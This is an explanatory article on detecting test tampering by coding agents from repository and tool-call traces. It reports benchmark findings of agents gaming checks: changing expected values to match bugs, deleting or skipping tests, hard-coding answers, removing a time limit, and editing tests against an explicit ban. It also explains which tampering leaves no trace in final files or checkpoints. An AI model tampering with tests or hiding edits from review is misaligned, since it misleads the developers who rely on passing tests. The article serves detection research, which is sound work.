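# Detecting test tampering by coding agents from repository and tool-call traces

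## Tests, coding agents and the records they leave

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code base in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands. Such agents are now common in ordinary software projects. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agent use in 22% to 29% of 128,018 active GitHub repositories as of February 2026, a count cited in *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026). Developers and researchers usually judge an agent's work by running the project's tests, and treat the work as done if they pass.

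Test tampering means changing the tests, the test setup or the way the tests run, without permission, so that faulty or missing work passes. An agent that can edit the whole project can usually edit the tests too, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that models did so against explicit instructions. Two records help to detect tampering. The repository trace consists of the commits, file differences and settings changes the agent leaves behind. The tool-call trace is a time-ordered log of the agent's file reads, edits, commands and their outputs. Neither record alone is enough to establish whether an agent tampered, largely because honest programming also changes tests.

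### What a test checks

A unit test is a short piece of code that checks a small part of a program, such as one function or one class. In its simplest form, as Google's *Testing Overview* describes it, a test passes an input to the system and verifies the output. Consider a function, `parse_number`, that turns text into a number. The project follows the continental European convention, in which a comma marks the decimal point, so the text "1,500" means one and a half:

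```
def test_decimal_comma():
    assert parse_number("1,500") == 1.5
```

The second line is an assertion, which fails the test if its condition is false. It also contains the test oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the code's behavior is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle more formally as a partial function from sequences of inputs and observed responses to true or false. The function is partial because it need not return a value for every sequence. The test above checks only one input, so a function that returned 1.5 for every text would pass it.

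Some outputs, such as a formatted report or a web page, are too long to write into an assertion. Programmers often save such an output in a golden file, and the test compares each new output with it. Barr and colleagues list earlier versions of a system among the sources from which testers can derive an oracle, and many golden files are made from an earlier version's output. A pass then means that the output has not changed, but it may still be wrong. If someone regenerates the golden file from broken code, the test will pass on the broken output.

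A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but they limit what a test can detect. Google's guidance on unit testing gives the example of a test that checks only whether the program issued the command to save a user record. If a bug deletes the record a moment later, the test still passes.

Tests can also stay in the project without running. A skipped test has a marker that tells the test harness (the code and settings that find, run and report tests) not to run it, and the harness then reports a skip instead of a failure. Programmers skip tests for good reasons, such as when a test works only on one operating system. Tests may also share preparation code, such as code that creates a temporary database or starts a server. The manual for Python's built-in testing library calls this shared code a fixture.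 Changing a fixture can alter the results of many tests without changing the tests themselves.

Most larger projects use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the project and runs its tests on each proposed change. Many projects only merge a change after its CI run passes. The settings that determine which tests run are often stored in the same repository as the code, so anyone who can edit the repository can change them.

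### How the agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. For a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

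Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent told to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The final run gives the agent its evidence of success, but a passing run looks much the same whether the agent repaired the source file or altered the test, and no step in the loop distinguishes the two.

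### What each record shows and misses

Every pass through the loop adds to the tool-call trace. Bolin's sample from Codex shows a request to print a file, with the command and working directory, followed by an entry with the output and the same identifier. An earlier entry for the model's reasoning contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block, so a reader can see everything the agent did but only a summary of why. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine. That file is a better source than the model's working context, which the software summarizes when the context fills up.

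The repository trace is sparser but easier to obtain, since version control keeps it automatically. In collaborative projects, an agent's work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that developers review before merging. Milanese and colleagues identify agents by the marks they tend to leave there: characteristic branch names, automated accounts, and commit lines that credit the agent as co-author. These marks show that an agent took part, but not which lines it wrote and which a person revised afterwards.

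The greater loss is everything that happened between commits. Negara, Vakilian and colleagues measured this loss for human programmers in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code*. They recorded the edits 24 Java developers made in their editors and, for the 15 whose commits they could capture, compared those edits with what reached version control. On average, 37% of code changes never reached it because later changes to the same code overwrote them. Most of the lost changes (78%) were real edits, rather than undoing earlier work or switching code off and on. Version control also kept no record of when the developers ran their tests. The percentages may well differ for agents, but overwritten changes are lost in the same way. An agent that deletes a test, runs the suite, and restores the test before committing leaves no sign of this in the final files.

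Some misconduct leaves no sign in the final files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents in training, describes agents that look up the original developers' solution and submit it. The paper treats the resulting patch as having passed illegitimately, though the source of the solution can be found only in the log of commands.

The tool-call trace also has gaps. A log entry may show that the agent ran a script but not which files the script rewrote. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, Claude Code's feature for undoing edits tracks changes that the agent makes with its editing tools but misses changes made through shell commands such as `sed -i`, which rewrites a file in place. Anthropic also warns that the feature usually misses edits by subagents (helper agents to which the main one delegates work) and edits that people make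 outside the session. A detector that looked only at calls to the editing tools would miss the same changes. Comparing the repository before and after the run catches all of them, provided they are still in the files at the end.

An investigator can join the two records. Cline, another coding agent, commits the state of the project to a second, hidden repository after every tool use. These snapshots make it possible to match each command to its effect on the files, including effects the agent later reversed.

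### Attempts and successful exploits

Test tampering is one form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what it is meant to measure. If four of ten tests fail and the agent deletes those four, the remaining six all pass, but the faults are still in the code. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, defines reward hacking more widely to include obtaining the reference solution or hidden tests through a channel meant to stay closed. An agent that copies a solution this way has hacked its reward without tampering with any test.

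Tampering does not always work. If two tests fail and the agent deletes one of them, the suite still fails. Tampering counts as an attempt whatever its result, and as a successful exploit only if it also made faulty work pass. To tell whether the work was faulty, researchers often use held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which run after it has finished. The evaluation harness in *FrogNano* also discards the agent's changes to any test file that the hidden tests cover and installs the hidden version before grading. Editing those files therefore does not help the agent pass, but it is still an attempt.

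Attempted exploits can far outnumber successful ones. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small language model solve programming problems with a test file it could edit. In 15,200 test runs, they counted 2,478 attempts but only 333 successful exploits, about 13% of the attempts. Attempts also included tricks such as writing the expected outputs directly into the solution, but 98% involved a modified test. The instructions told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so these numbers don't measure how often agents tamper in normal use. However, a detector tuned to successful exploits would target only a small part of the behaviour seen here.

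### Measuring a detector

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain tampering. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain tampering, the base rate is 1%. Recall is the share of runs with tampering that the detector flags, so if it flags 99 of the 100, recall is 99%. The false positive rate is the share of runs without tampering that it flags. If it flags 99 of those 9,900 runs, the false positive rate is 1%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain tampering. In this example, the detector flags 198 runs and 99 of them contain tampering, so precision is only 50%.

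Recall of 99% at a false positive rate of 1% is what Jiang and colleagues report for their best low-cost detector, which combines features of the final files with the model's internal states. A reader might expect such a detector to be nearly always right when it raises an alarm, but that depends on the base rate. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

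Attempts made up 16.3% of the runs with editable tests in *HACKTRACE*. At that base rate, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 95%, nearly double the precision at a base rate of 1%.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The AUC measures how well the scores separate tampering runs from innocent ones, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a random tampering run scores higher than a random innocent one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two tampering runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two innocent runs score 0.5 and 0.1, the tampering run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

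Jiang and colleagues compute the AUC separately for each programming problem and then average the results. Otherwise a detector could do well just by recognising the problems on which the model cheats most. Their results also depended heavily on the training labels. A simple classifier using 22 features of the final code and tests reached an AUC of 0.991 at detecting tampering attempts when its training labels marked attempts. When the labels marked only successful exploits, the same kind of classifier fell to 0.246, meaning it usually ranked innocent runs above tampering ones.

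### Three runs of one example

Three runs involving the test for `parse_number` show why detection is hard. In each run, an agent receives an issue (a written request to change the program), and the test initially expects 1.5.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code returns at the start | 1500 | 1500 | 1.5 |
| Issue | "1,500" wrongly gives 1500 | "1,500" wrongly gives 1500 | Switch to English number format |
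| Agent's change to the code | Returns 1.5 | None | Returns 1500 |
| Agent's change to the expected value | None | 1.5 becomes 1500 | 1.5 becomes 1500 |
| Test at the end | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Code does what the issue asks | Yes | No | Yes |

Run A is an ordinary repair. In run B the agent leaves the bug in place and changes the expected value to match it, which is test tampering and a successful exploit. In run C the comma now has a different meaning because English format uses it to separate thousands, so the old expected value is wrong and the agent has to replace it. Negara and colleagues describe the same situation with a test that expects a parser to find five elements in a text. A new parsing rule changes the count, and the developer must update the number. Such a change is a legitimate test edit, meaning one that the task asks for or that a real change in required behaviour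 makes necessary.

Under Google's similar guidance, fixing a bug should not require changes to existing tests, but changing the system's established behaviour should. By that rule, the edit in run B is suspect and the edit in run C is expected. But applying the rule requires knowing the change requested in the issue, which the test diff does not show.

Runs B and C contain exactly the same weakening edit, a change after which a test accepts behaviour it used to reject, whatever the reason for the change. Both runs end with code that returns 1500 and a test that expects 1500. Only run C changes the code, but an agent in run B could remove that difference by harmlessly rewording the function. The order of events may not help much either. If the agent in run C changes the code before running the tests, its log will show a failing test, an edit to the expected value and a passing test, just as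 in run B. The two runs differ in the request in the issue and in what the code did before the agent began.

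## Deciding when a test edit counts as tampering

Runs B and C end with the same edit to the same test, so a rule based only on the edit must label both runs the same way. To separate them, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent had permission to change tests, whether the required behaviour changed, whether the edited test still detects the fault, and whether the agent reported the edit.

### The four questions

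Permission alone can make a test edit legitimate. If the user asks the agent to delete the tests for an old parser, deleting them is legitimate, however much it weakens the test suite. General access to the test files is much weaker evidence that an edit is legitimate. Jiang and colleagues told their model that it could edit both the solution and the test file, yet they still counted test tampering as a shortcut. When they removed the words "by any means necessary" and left the access in place, the model took shortcuts in 593 of 3,040 runs (19.5%), 570 of them by editing tests. Few developers who give an agent access to the tests would accept edits of that kind. If the user bans test edits, any edit breaches the instructions, but the breach alone doesn't show that faulty work passed. Many requests don't mention tests, so reviewers have to use the other questions to judge the edit.

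The required behaviour comes from the issue, the documentation and anything the user adds later. Code is faulty if it doesn't match that behaviour, so returning 1500 is a fault in run B and returning 1.5 is a fault in run C.

A reviewer can often answer the third question by putting the fault back and running the edited test. In run B, the faulty code is the code the agent started with, and the edited test passes on it, so the test no longer detects the fault. In run C, the old code returns 1.5, which is now wrong, and the edited test correctly fails on it. Running the edited test on the starting code would mislead a reviewer who had skipped the question about required behaviour, because only the issue shows which result is the fault.

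The version of the test that matters is the one that produced the passing result. It may differ from the version in the final files, because an agent can restore a deleted test after the run.

A test edit can still be tampering if the agent reports it, because reporting neither gives the agent permission nor makes the test stricter. Suppose the agent in run B writes, "I changed the expected value because I could not fix the parser." The edit is still tampering because the test passes despite the bug, but the user knows about it and can reject the work. Reporting matters more when the required behaviour is unclear, because the user can then decide what it should be. Otherwise, the agent's guess stays in the test suite without the user being told. A message such as "updated tests" hardly counts as a report, since it doesn't tell the user what the tests stopped checking.

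An edit therefore counts as tampering if the user did not permit it and the test that now passes no longer catches a fault it used to catch. A forbidden edit that leaves the check intact should be labelled separately as a breach of instructions. If the required behaviour cannot be established, a person should review the case.

### Hard cases

The table applies these questions to runs B and C and to four cases that are harder to classify, assuming that the user did not ask for the edit.

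| Edit | Did the required behaviour change? | Did the test behind the pass still reject the fault? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run B: expected value changed to match the bug | No | No | Tampering |
| Run C: expected value changed to match the new format | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| Wrong expected value corrected | No | Yes | No tampering, but a breach if the user banned test edits |
| Flaky test skipped | No | No | Depends on reruns and on the agent's report |
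| Timeout raised | No | Only if slow code is no fault | Depends on whether the task requires speed |
| Test deleted after it passed | No | Yes | No tampering, but probably unwanted |

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the code stays the same. To check an agent's claim that a test is flaky, a reviewer can run the original test repeatedly on the code as it stood before the agent began. If the test sometimes fails there, the agent's work is not the only cause of the failures. Ten reruns can miss this, because a test that fails one time in five will pass all ten about 11% of the time. Flakiness can come from a real bug in the program, such as two processes writing to the same record at once. The best repair removes the source of randomness and keeps the assertion. If the agent skips a flaky test and reports it, the user can decide whether to accept losing the test,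 but skipping a test that fails only on the agent's code is tampering.

Raising a timeout from one second to ten makes the test accept programs it used to reject. Many time limits exist only to stop a hung test, and in those cases a slower program breaks no requirement. But if the issue asks for faster code, the same edit removes the check that the work has to pass. The size of the increase doesn't show which case applies.

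People applying such rules will sometimes disagree. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed generated agent logs, marking whether each was realistic and whether it contained reward hacking. About 81% of the logs passed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82. The engineers rejected more logs in the subjective categories, such as manipulating a program's running time, so the overall kappa may overstate how well people would agree on whether a raised timeout counts as tampering.

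### A bug or an obsolete test

Long before coding agents existed, developers had to ask whether the required behaviour had changed. When a test fails after a code change, either the new code has a bug or the test is obsolete, meaning that it checks behaviour that is no longer required. Tools that repair tests automatically typically treat the test as obsolete and search for an edit that makes it pass. In run B, such a tool could make the same edit as the tampering agent, replacing 1.5 with 1500.

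Software-engineering researchers have also tried to automate this decision for Java programs. They collected test failures whose cause was known and described each one by features that might be related to the cause. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by asking a series of simple questions about their features, to label new failures as bugs or obsolete tests. The researchers tested it within one version of a program, across versions and between two programs, and judged it effective, but two programs are weak evidence that it would work generally. Transfer between programs matters most for detecting tampering, because a project that has just begun to use an agent may have no labelled failures to train on.

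Getting correct labels is also difficult. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017) examined real test failures in 61 projects that used Travis CI, a continuous integration service. They classified each failure as a flaky test, a bug in the program, or a broken or obsolete test, according to how the developers resolved it. This method is reasonable when the developers are trying to repair the right thing. But it would label the test in run B obsolete, because the agent resolved the failure by editing the test. A classifier trained on many such labels would learn to classify tampering as legitimate test maintenance.

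The problem is easier in one respect when an agent made the edit, because agents usually start from a written request. The issues in runs B and C specify the number format. With a vaguer issue, such as "totals look wrong on some invoices", the reviewer would face the same uncertainty that developers have always had.

### EvilGenie: three detectors compared with human review

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three ways of detecting reward hacking on the same agent runs. The researchers used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a script that ran them, and could read, edit and run all four files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and did not tell the agents about them.

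Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous. In some, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, and in others a test case contradicted the problem statement. GPT-5 found seven of them, and the researchers found the other two while reviewing runs.

Gabor and colleagues ran three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The counts below, calculated from their published percentages, cover the clear problems. A heuristic solution handles many cases, for example by searching small inputs and guessing on large ones, but does not solve the problem in general. The researchers called this misaligned behaviour but did not count it as reward hacking.

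| Outcome on the 145 clear problems | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers to test cases | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited a test file | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted a test file | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. None of the agents changed a test file in these problems. Some of the problems were nearly impossible to pass honestly, so the higher rate of hard-coding is not surprising.

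The researchers reviewed by hand all 27 runs that any detector flagged and spot-checked some of the rest. They assumed the other unflagged runs were honest. A hack that every detector missed would therefore usually count as honest work, which could make the detectors' recall look better than it was.

#### Held-out tests

The held-out tests flagged a run if its solution passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. They flagged fourteen runs across all 154 problems. Seven were reward hacking and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts, three of them too slow and one missing an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one held-out test, so requiring two failures would have removed the false alarms, though it might also have missed some real hacks.

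The method also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered the problem poorly. Two of its three hard-coding runs on clear problems failed even the visible tests, so the rule never applied to them. Held-out tests are better suited to finding successful exploits than failed attempts, and they find those exploits only if they include cases the solution gets wrong.

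#### The language-model judge

The judge was a language model that received the problem statement and the agent's final solution and classified the solution as reward hacking, heuristic or legitimate. Gabor and colleagues compared seven models in this role on the 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which human reviewers labeled as reward hacking. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 missed no reward hacking there but raised one false alarm, over a correct solution with an adjustable parameter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, missed four cases.

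Across all 308 runs, GPT-5 had a false positive rate of 1% and missed two of the 12 hacks, a recall of 83%. With so few hacks, a 95% confidence interval for that recall is roughly 55% to 95%. Gabor and colleagues compare these results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found the same recall on its own tasks but a false positive rate of 4.6%.

Both of GPT-5's misses as a judge were on ambiguous problems. One problem asked for positive integers, but a faulty test case required the answer 3 and 0 for the input 27. Codex added a special branch to its solution that produced this wrong answer. The judge was not given the test cases, so it could easily have mistaken the branch for an honest error. Its good results therefore apply mostly to cheating inside the solution. If an agent rewrote the test script and submitted an innocent-looking solution, the judge would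 have no evidence of the rewrite.

#### The file-edit flags

Only the file-edit detector looked directly for changes to the tests. It flagged any edit or deletion of the test script or the file of test cases. Across the three agents' 462 runs, it raised six flags, all on Gemini CLI. The paper's main text reports six deletions, but its results tables and a fuller account list five deletions and one edit. All six flagged runs ended with a correct solution.

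In the five deletions, Gemini removed the test script after its solution had passed. In one log, it wrote before starting work: "And finally, I will remove the test file." It then solved the problem, ran the tests, deleted the files and reported the deletion. Gabor and colleagues suggest that Gemini had learned in training to clean up test files it had written itself. They class the deletions as misaligned behaviour, because few users would want them, but not as reward hacking, because they did not help the solution pass.

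The four questions lead to the same result. The original tests passed on the finished solution, so the later deletion did not hide a failure. The final files alone would not show this, because the test is missing from them whether it was deleted after passing or because it failed. The tool-call trace can distinguish the two cases if it shows the unedited tests passing after the last change to the solution. Even then, the user has lost a test that could have caught a future bug.

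Gemini's single edit to the test script is harder to excuse because it removed the time limit. Gemini made the edit after its first test run failed, apparently because it believed the script handled input and output incorrectly. The final solution was correct and worked with the original script, but Gabor and colleagues still classed the run as reward hacking. Speed is part of the task in contest programming, and three honest solutions in the same experiment failed hidden tests because they were too slow. A test without a time limit could have passed such a solution. The edit was therefore an attempt at tampering, though not a successful exploit.

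One of the six flags was an attempted exploit and none was a successful one, so treating every changed test file as cheating would have been wrong five times out of six. But six flags from one agent on short contest problems are weak evidence of the detector's precision in a large project. Gabor and colleagues note that an edit might only add a useful comment, which this detector would also flag.

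### Correcting a wrong test after a ban

The hardest disagreement is over an agent that finds a test is wrong and corrects it despite an instruction to leave the tests alone. Zhong and colleagues created this situation in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the written task. One altered test, for example, requires a prime-checking function to reject 7. The instructions said "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", and the strictest version told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test. The researchers counted every pass as cheating, even if the agent passed by restoring the correct expected value.

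Gabor and colleagues object that many of these cases involve an agent correcting a wrong test. They accept that the agents broke an explicit instruction, but argue that without that instruction the correction would be "arguably desirable behavior". A developer would normally want a test fixed if it asserts that 7 is not prime. The objection affects a large part of the results for some models. On one set of impossible tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by modifying tests, though some of those modifications may not have been corrections.

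The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over whether the label should record disobedience or faulty work. An agent that restores the right answer for 7 in the test and writes a correct function has disobeyed the ban on editing tests, but its code does what the task asks. Another agent might obey the ban but break the program by making its function treat 7 as a special case. If a detector labels both runs "cheating", a user cannot tell whether to check the code or the agent's compliance. Recording disobedience and faulty work separately avoids this and fits both positions reasonably well.

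There is still a good argument for enforcing the ban. An agent can be mistaken about which test is wrong, and the agent in run B could defend its edit by saying that 1.5 was an error. The instructions in *ImpossibleBench* resolved such disputes by giving the written task priority over the tests. Ordinary projects often have no such ranking, and a strange expected value may record a requirement that is written nowhere else. Some of the impossible tasks contain two contradictory assertions, so an agent that edits the tests has to choose which one to remove. Gabor and colleagues count correcting a faulty test as reward hacking in their own benchmark, though they allow that it may be expected behaviour in software development.

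A ban on editing tests is easier to defend when the agent has another way to proceed. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person, which ended the run immediately. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option did little harm to results on the ordinary, solvable tasks. If an agent has this option and still silently corrects the test, a reviewer can reasonably hold that against it, even if the correction was right.

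## How human developers change, disable and delete tests

Developers change, skip and delete tests as part of ordinary maintenance, and a tampering detector should not flag most of these changes. The best evidence on this maintenance comes from repository-mining studies, which use programs to compare successive versions of a project. Most of the project histories described here end by 2020, before coding agents were common, so people wrote nearly all of the changes in them.

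The simplest detector would flag any change to a test. Gousios and colleagues found test changes in 33% of pull requests across 291 selected Ruby, Python, Java and Scala projects, a figure cited in *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs* (2021). Unless a large share of those changes were improper, this detector would flag about a third of legitimate pull requests.

Limiting the rule to bug fixes, which under Google's guidance should not require changes to existing tests, would help somewhat. Levin and Yehudai studied 61 open-source projects in *The Co-Evolution of Test Maintenance and Code Maintenance* (2017). According to Milanese and colleagues, in half of those projects fewer than a quarter of bug-fixing commits touched tests. Some of the commits that did touch tests presumably added a new test for the bug, which is good practice and does not weaken the test suite.

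A commit that changes only tests is not suspicious in itself. *On How Developers Test Open Source Software Systems* (Zaidman, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2007) examined three projects and found that testing usually began later in a project's life and came in phases.

### Why developers delete tests

Deleting a failing test is a crude form of tampering, but developers also do it for good reasons. Pinto, Sinha and Orso, in *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution* (2012), studied 88 releases of six open-source Java programs, containing 14,312 tests in all. For each pair of consecutive releases, their tool, TestEvol, ran the old tests on the new program and the new tests on the old program. It recorded whether each test passed, failed an assertion, crashed or used code that did not exist. Running the old tests on the new program shows what result a deleted test would have given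 if the developers had kept it.

| Change between two releases | Number | Share of all test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test added | 9,775 | 56.1% |
| Test modified, old version still passed | 3,990 | 22.9% |
| Test modified, old version failed (a repair) | 1,121 | 6.4% |
| Test deleted, no longer compiled | 1,482 | 8.5% |
| Test deleted, would still have passed | 947 | 5.4% |
| Test deleted, ran but failed | 112 | 0.6% |

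Developers deleted 1,594 tests that failed on the new program and repaired 1,121. Of the deleted tests, 93% no longer compiled because they used a class or method that the new program lacked, which suggests that most were not deleted just because they were inconvenient. In JodaTime, a date and time library, developers removed a method that returned the Buddhist calendar and deleted the test that called it. A test can also stop compiling because a method takes different arguments, and a developer could repair such a test. But Pinto and colleagues checked ten of the deleted tests that no longer compiled, and in each case the developers had removed the function or replaced it with something that needed new tests.

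The 112 deleted tests that still ran but failed are more worrying, because an agent that deletes a test to hide a bug leaves the same evidence. Pinto and colleagues examined 30 of them at random and judged all 30 obsolete. One, from the charting library JFreeChart, checked that asking for the year before 1900 returned nothing. The next release accepted earlier years, so the test failed and the developers deleted it. As in run C, the required behaviour had changed. The sample is small, so up to about 10% of such deletions could still have been improper.

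The 947 deleted tests that would still have passed are harder to explain, because developers didn't have to remove them. Pinto and colleagues measured branch coverage, the share of the program's decision branches that the tests exercise, with and without each deleted test. Coverage was the same in 75% of cases, and a check of ten tests suggested that developers had moved or renamed them. For example, the developers of Gson, a data-conversion library, moved a test of text arrays to another class and gave it a longer name. A detector that matches tests only by name would count this as a deletion and an addition.

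Coverage fell in the other 25% of cases, and Pinto and colleagues found no definite explanation. They suspected that a moved test sometimes exercised slightly different code. The share was much higher in Commons Math, a mathematics library, where 78 of 128 deletions reduced coverage. Lost coverage is a reason to look more closely at a deletion, but honest developers also caused it fairly often.

A detector can usefully distinguish deletions of tests that still run and fail on the finished code from other test deletions. Only 112 of the 2,541 deletions, about one in 23, removed such a test. A rule limited to these would have ignored most ordinary deletions while still catching an agent that removes a test its code cannot pass. The rule would need some adjustment for Python, where calling a missing function usually causes an error when the test loads or runs. These figures are shares of test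 changes, and a single agent run may contain many or none, so they do not give a false positive rate per run.

### When the tested code goes

A detector can partly explain a deleted test by finding the code the test checked. Marsavina, Romano and Zaidman, in *Studying Fine-Grained Co-Evolution Patterns of Production and Test Code* (2014), looked for such links in the commit histories of five Java projects. They ran each test separately to record which production code (the program itself, not its tests) it exercised, then searched for rules of the form "if developers make this change to a class, they make that change to its tests". A rule's confidence is the share of cases with the first change that also have the second.

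Only one pattern held in all five projects. When developers removed a production class, they also removed its test class, with confidence between 0.936 and 0.998. This is unsurprising, because a leftover test class would normally stop the project from compiling. Habits varied much more when developers added a class. In Commons Lang, a well-tested utility library, they added a test class for about 64% of new production classes. In PMD, a tool that checks source code for likely mistakes, they added none for about 91%. A baseline built from one project could therefore make normal work in another look strange.

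The high confidence for removed classes is the chance that a test class is deleted when the class it tests is removed. A detector needs the reverse, which is the chance that the tested code has been removed when a test is deleted. Suppose developers remove 100 classes along with 97 of their test classes, and also delete 97 test classes whose code remains. The confidence is 97%, but removed code explains only half of the deleted test classes. Pinto and colleagues measured something closer to what a detector needs, finding that 58% of all deleted tests no longer compiled.

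A test's deletion can also be hard to link to the removal of the code it tested when the two happen in different commits. PMD's developers deleted one test class two commits after the class it tested, and the project had compilation errors in between. A detector that examined only the later commit would find a deleted test but no removed code. Comparing the repository before and after the whole task avoids this problem.

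A code change in the same commit as a test change doesn't necessarily explain it. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,175 cases in eight Java projects where developers removed a comment, such as a TODO, that admitted a weakness in the code. About 12.5% of the commits also added tests, but only 3.4% added tests aimed at the weakness, so roughly three quarters of the commits that added tests had added them for something else. Recording which code each test exercises, as Marsavina and colleagues did, gives a much stronger link than a shared commit.

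### How developers repair failing tests

The edit in runs B and C changes only an expected value. Human repairs of this kind were unusual in the programs that Pinto and colleagues studied. Of the 1,121 test repairs, 111 (9.9%) changed only assertions, and 61 (5.4%) changed an expected value, sometimes along with other parts of the test.

Most repairs adapted tests to changes in how the program had to be called. Nearly half added a method call, and about as many deleted one or dropped an argument from a call. In Gson, for example, developers removed one argument from a constructor, the code that creates an object. They then removed that argument from the call in the test and kept the check that followed. Repairs of this kind let the test run again without changing what it accepts.

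Developers removed an assertion in 271 repairs (24%), much more often than they changed an expected value, and added one in 233 (21%). The same repair could do both, for instance to replace an outdated check with a better one, so the count of removals overstates how often tests became weaker. Developers also removed assertions from tests that were already passing, so a weakening edit can occur without a failing test to prompt it. Pinto and colleagues noticed these removals among the 3,990 modifications that were not repairs, but did not count them.

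Some tools are designed to make these edits. Daniel and colleagues introduced ReAssert in 2009 to suggest repairs for failing Java tests. Pinto and colleagues list its seven strategies, six of which alter the failing assertion. One replaces the expected value with the value the program returned, and another reverses a comparison, for example from "greater than" to "less than". The seventh catches the error that a method call raises, so that the error no longer fails the test.

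A test that checks for equality can pass only if the expected value matches the program's output, so finding that a new expected value matches exactly does not help distinguish honest edits from dishonest ones. Comparing the new value with the issue or the documentation is more informative.

The human figures probably understate how often repairs occur during a single task. Pinto and colleagues also studied 17 internal versions of PMD from 2004, spaced one to six weeks apart. Repairs made up 20% of the test changes between those versions, compared with 9% between PMD's official releases. The researchers suggest that developers repaired some tests several times between releases, which comparing releases would count only once. An agent's run usually covers a much shorter period, so even the 2004 versions may be too far apart to show how often repairs occur within a run.

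A new release may combine months of work, including many changes to how the program is called, while an agent is often asked to fix one small bug. An honest agent fixing such a bug would probably make fewer of the repairs that dominate the human figures. Those figures also leave out regenerated golden files, since the study compared test code and not the data the tests read.

### Skipped tests and expected failures

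Instead of skipping a test, developers can mark it as an expected failure. The harness still runs the test but does not count its failure against the project. In *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015) explain why honest projects use both skips and expected failures. They work on OpenWorm, an open project to simulate a roundworm, where contributors often write tests before the code. CI would reject their early contributions because the tests for unwritten code would fail. Marking those tests as expected failures lets the work continue and keeps the missing features visible.

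Similarly, OpenWorm's contributors often add tests for facts about the worm before anyone has entered those facts in the database, and skip the tests until the data arrives. No check is lost, because the test and the skip are both new. But when an agent skips a test that was in the project before it started, making that test pass may be the agent's task, so a detector should not excuse the skip just because the test had never passed.

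Kim, Yang and colleagues, in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (2021), measured how often developers disable tests and what happens next. They traced 15 large, popular Java systems through about 122,000 commits, from January 2015 to January 2020. Their program looked for tests that developers had marked as ignored or disabled, stripped of the marker that identifies them as tests, or commented out. In a manual check of 584 detections, 97% were correct.

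The study found 3,111 changes that disabled a test or a whole class of tests. They occurred in 949 commits, about 0.8% of all commits, which is far less than the share of pull requests that change tests. The share of pull requests that disable tests would be higher than 0.8%, because a pull request often contains several commits, but skips are still a much more selective warning sign than test changes in general. The count excludes tests in which developers commented out only an assertion, and it covers only changes that reached the main branch. Short-lived skips on other branches could be much more common.

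By the end of the study period, developers had re-enabled 30% of the 3,017 disabled tests and deleted 28%, while 41% were still disabled. The reported median time was 39 days to re-enabling and 92 days to deletion, and the remaining tests had been disabled for a median of 793 days. These times appear to summarise averages, perhaps one per project, because the shortest time to re-enabling is 8.4 days even though developers reversed some mistakes immediately. They give a fair idea of how long skips last but little information about quick reversals.

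In 582 of the 1,011 changes that re-enabled a test, developers did not edit the test, which suggests that the cause of the problem often lay outside it. A long-disabled test may therefore still be a correct check.

### Why developers disable tests

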